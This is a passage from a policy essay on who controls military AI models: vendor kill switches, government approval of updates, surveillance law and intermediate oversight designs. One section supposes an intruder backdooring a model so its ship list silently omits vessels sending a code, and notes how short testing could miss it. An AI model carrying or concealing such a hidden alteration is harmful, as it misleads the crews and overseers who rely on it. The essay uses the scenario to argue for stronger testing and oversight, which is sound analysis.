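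A vendor kill switch looks more attractive if the developer's warning fails. The warning might arrive on a Friday night at a contracting office that cannot reach the ships, or a senior official might read it and decide that stopping would be too embarrassing. The developer would then know about the danger but be unable to prevent it. Defenders of the clause have to accept that people could die whom the developer might have saved.

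Defenders of the ban can answer that a company with a kill switch would also cause deaths, perhaps more, because it would act without knowing what the operation required. Neither side can reliably estimate the numbers. But a faster way for the developer to warn the commander would be worth building whoever has the final say, because it would reduce the risk of a missed warning without creating the risk of an ill-informed shutdown.

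### An intruder at the developer

Suppose an intruder steals the password of an engineer at the same developer and alters the next version of the model so that its list leaves out any ship that transmits a particular code. If the developer can update the model directly, the altered version could reach the fleet within minutes. The crews would probably not notice, because nothing on the list would show that a ship was missing.

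An approval step gives the agency's testers the new version first. They might find the fault, and if they do not, the delay still gives the developer time to discover the theft. This is the strongest argument for the assurance clause because it does not depend on distrusting the developer.

Requiring approval would not always stop a malicious change. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in a SolarWinds software update, and thousands of customers, including US government agencies, installed it. The code stayed dormant for up to two weeks, so a short test could have missed it. Testers who did not know the intruder's code would probably approve the altered ship model too. They would have a better chance of catching the change if they ran the model alongside the old version on live data for several weeks and investigated every difference.

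If the altered version did pass, the developer might discover the break-in a month later and want the military to stop using the model at once. A developer's off switch would then be useful, but the intruder might also have found it and could have used it to shut down every military copy during an attack.

An intruder with the power to modify a model is more dangerous than one with the power to stop it. Crews notice a shutdown immediately and can go back to older methods, while a hidden change could mislead them for weeks. Security is therefore a stronger reason to restrict a vendor's changes than its shutdowns. But if the assurance clause's approval condition applies only to modification, the clause restricts shutdowns more tightly, because an agency could approve a vendor's change but not its shutdown.

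### Who decides what is lawful

In both thought experiments, the officials are trying to obey the law. Many critics of the administration worry more about an executive branch that decides for itself what the law allows. Hegseth demanded access to Claude for "every LAWFUL purpose". Executive branch lawyers are the first to decide which purposes are lawful, often in secret, and a court may not review their decision for years.

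The most detailed version of this worry is in a brief that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology asked to file in the D.C. Circuit case (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). They argue that no statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. They add that intelligence agencies interpret constitutional protections for such data narrowly, and that people have few effective ways to enforce the protections that exist.

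These arguments have some historical support. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorized the NSA's years-long bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them or was about to. Defenders of the existing system can reply that the courts and Congress ended the phone records program, but it took a leak of classified documents to start that process.

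A vendor's off switch would do little about unlawful surveillance. A developer that cannot see how an agency uses its model would not know when to use the switch, and its executives have no special authority to interpret the law. A usage restriction is more useful because it can force an argument before the surveillance begins, as Anthropic's refusal did. But the restriction's effect is limited, since the Pentagon can buy from a company that does not insist on it.

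Nguyen thinks Congress, rather than the executive branch alone, should set the limits. He wants the coming defense and intelligence bills to enact the main parts of NSPM-11, including the revised rules on autonomous weapons and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A statute would apply to every vendor, and a future defense secretary could not rewrite it.

But copying a ban on "unlawful" surveillance into a statute would not stop the legal purchases of data that worried Amodei. Congress would have to forbid specific kinds of purchases, or specific uses of AI to analyze the data.

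Horowitz supports the principle behind the government's argument. He wrote that experts from both parties have long wanted human commanders to remain responsible for military AI. But he objects that this "only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances", and he thinks the White House has spent 18 months showing that it sees no limits on executive power. He urged Congress to watch military AI closely as it writes this year's defense bill.

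This is a serious objection to the claim that officials answer to voters, because a chain of command provides accountability only if the people at the top accept outside checks. It is a weaker argument for giving vendors a kill switch, because the same companies would hold it under the next president, whom Horowitz might trust more.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center criticized NSPM-11 for what it leaves out. Biden's NSM-25 came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable. The governance policy due in September could fill part of the gap, because Trump wanted it to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules set minimum practices for high-impact AI.

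EPIC also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution and privacy laws protect many noncitizens too. The wording is a worrying signal to agencies, but it has little legal effect because the memorandum separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution, and a president cannot remove constitutional rights by memorandum. EPIC did not discuss the assurance clause, but its complaint is relevant to the clause because a developer's own restrictions matter more when the government sets fewer rules for itself.

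In June, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Senate Banking Committee to question Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the administration's AI policy, The Next Web reported. She wanted hearings on the administration's voluntary reviews of new models, which she called a "free pass" for AI companies, and on loopholes in export controls on AI chips. Her request was not about vendors' power over military models. She complained that the government controls AI companies too little, but someone who agrees with her could also want stricter limits on how the military uses their models.

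### Arrangements in between

The designs below fall between giving a vendor an off switch and giving it no influence. They would let a developer act on what it knows while leaving most decisions with the government. Parts of each already exist in contracts, company promises or NSPM-11.

A duty to warn would require the developer to report a serious fault within hours to a named officer, who would have to tell the model's users and record a decision. GSA already requires vendors to report changes that weaken safeguards, but allows them seven days. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks of its newest models. Neither the GSA rule nor Anthropic's promise requires an official to respond. Under a duty to warn, developers might protect themselves by reporting every small fault, and officials might then stop reading the reports.

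Joint approval would prevent either side from acting alone. NSPM-11 comes close to this for updates, since the developer usually has to build a new version and the government has to approve it. According to Michael, Anthropic proposed a form of joint approval for uses of Claude by suggesting that officials call for exceptions to its restrictions. The Pentagon had good reason to reject that, because an officer who needs an answer in minutes cannot depend on a company answering the phone. Joint approval of shutdowns is easier to defend, because an intruder at the developer could not shut the model off without a government official's approval. But if officials ignored a developer's warning, the developer could not shut the model off either.

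Emergency patches would let the developer install a narrow fix immediately, subject to later government review. OpenAI goes further by claiming "full discretion" over the classifiers on its classified service, with no mention of review. An emergency channel would also be a prime target for intruders, which is another reason to limit it to reversible filters and have an on-call official release each one.

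An independent evaluator would test models and hear disputes between developers and agencies. Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation, but he describes the national security agencies building it for themselves, so the evaluator would be independent of the vendors but not of the military.

Congress has created a more independent tester before. In 1983 it set up the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who checks whether new weapons work and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Even that office is vulnerable, since Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. An AI evaluator would need a protected budget to resist pressure from the secretary.

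| Design | If the developer finds a hidden fault | If an intruder alters an update | Closest existing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn | The commander hears quickly and decides | Helps once someone discovers the break-in | GSA's notice rule and Anthropic's promise on jailbreaks |
| Joint approval | Nothing changes until officials agree | Testers have a chance to stop it | NSPM-11's approval rule for changes |
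| Emergency patches | The developer can repair some faults at once | The altered update might get through | OpenAI's control of its classifiers |
| Independent evaluator | It may find the fault before deployment | It may notice the altered behavior | Nguyen's proposal |

A duty to warn combined with government approval of changes would handle both thought experiments fairly well, and an agency could write both requirements into a contract today. The hardest remaining case is an official who reads a sound warning and ignores it. A developer could be allowed to take that warning to a security-cleared evaluator, who could then inform the congressional committees that oversee the agency. This might take days, which is too long to protect the fishing boat, but officials would know in advance that someone outside their chain of command could learn what they decided.
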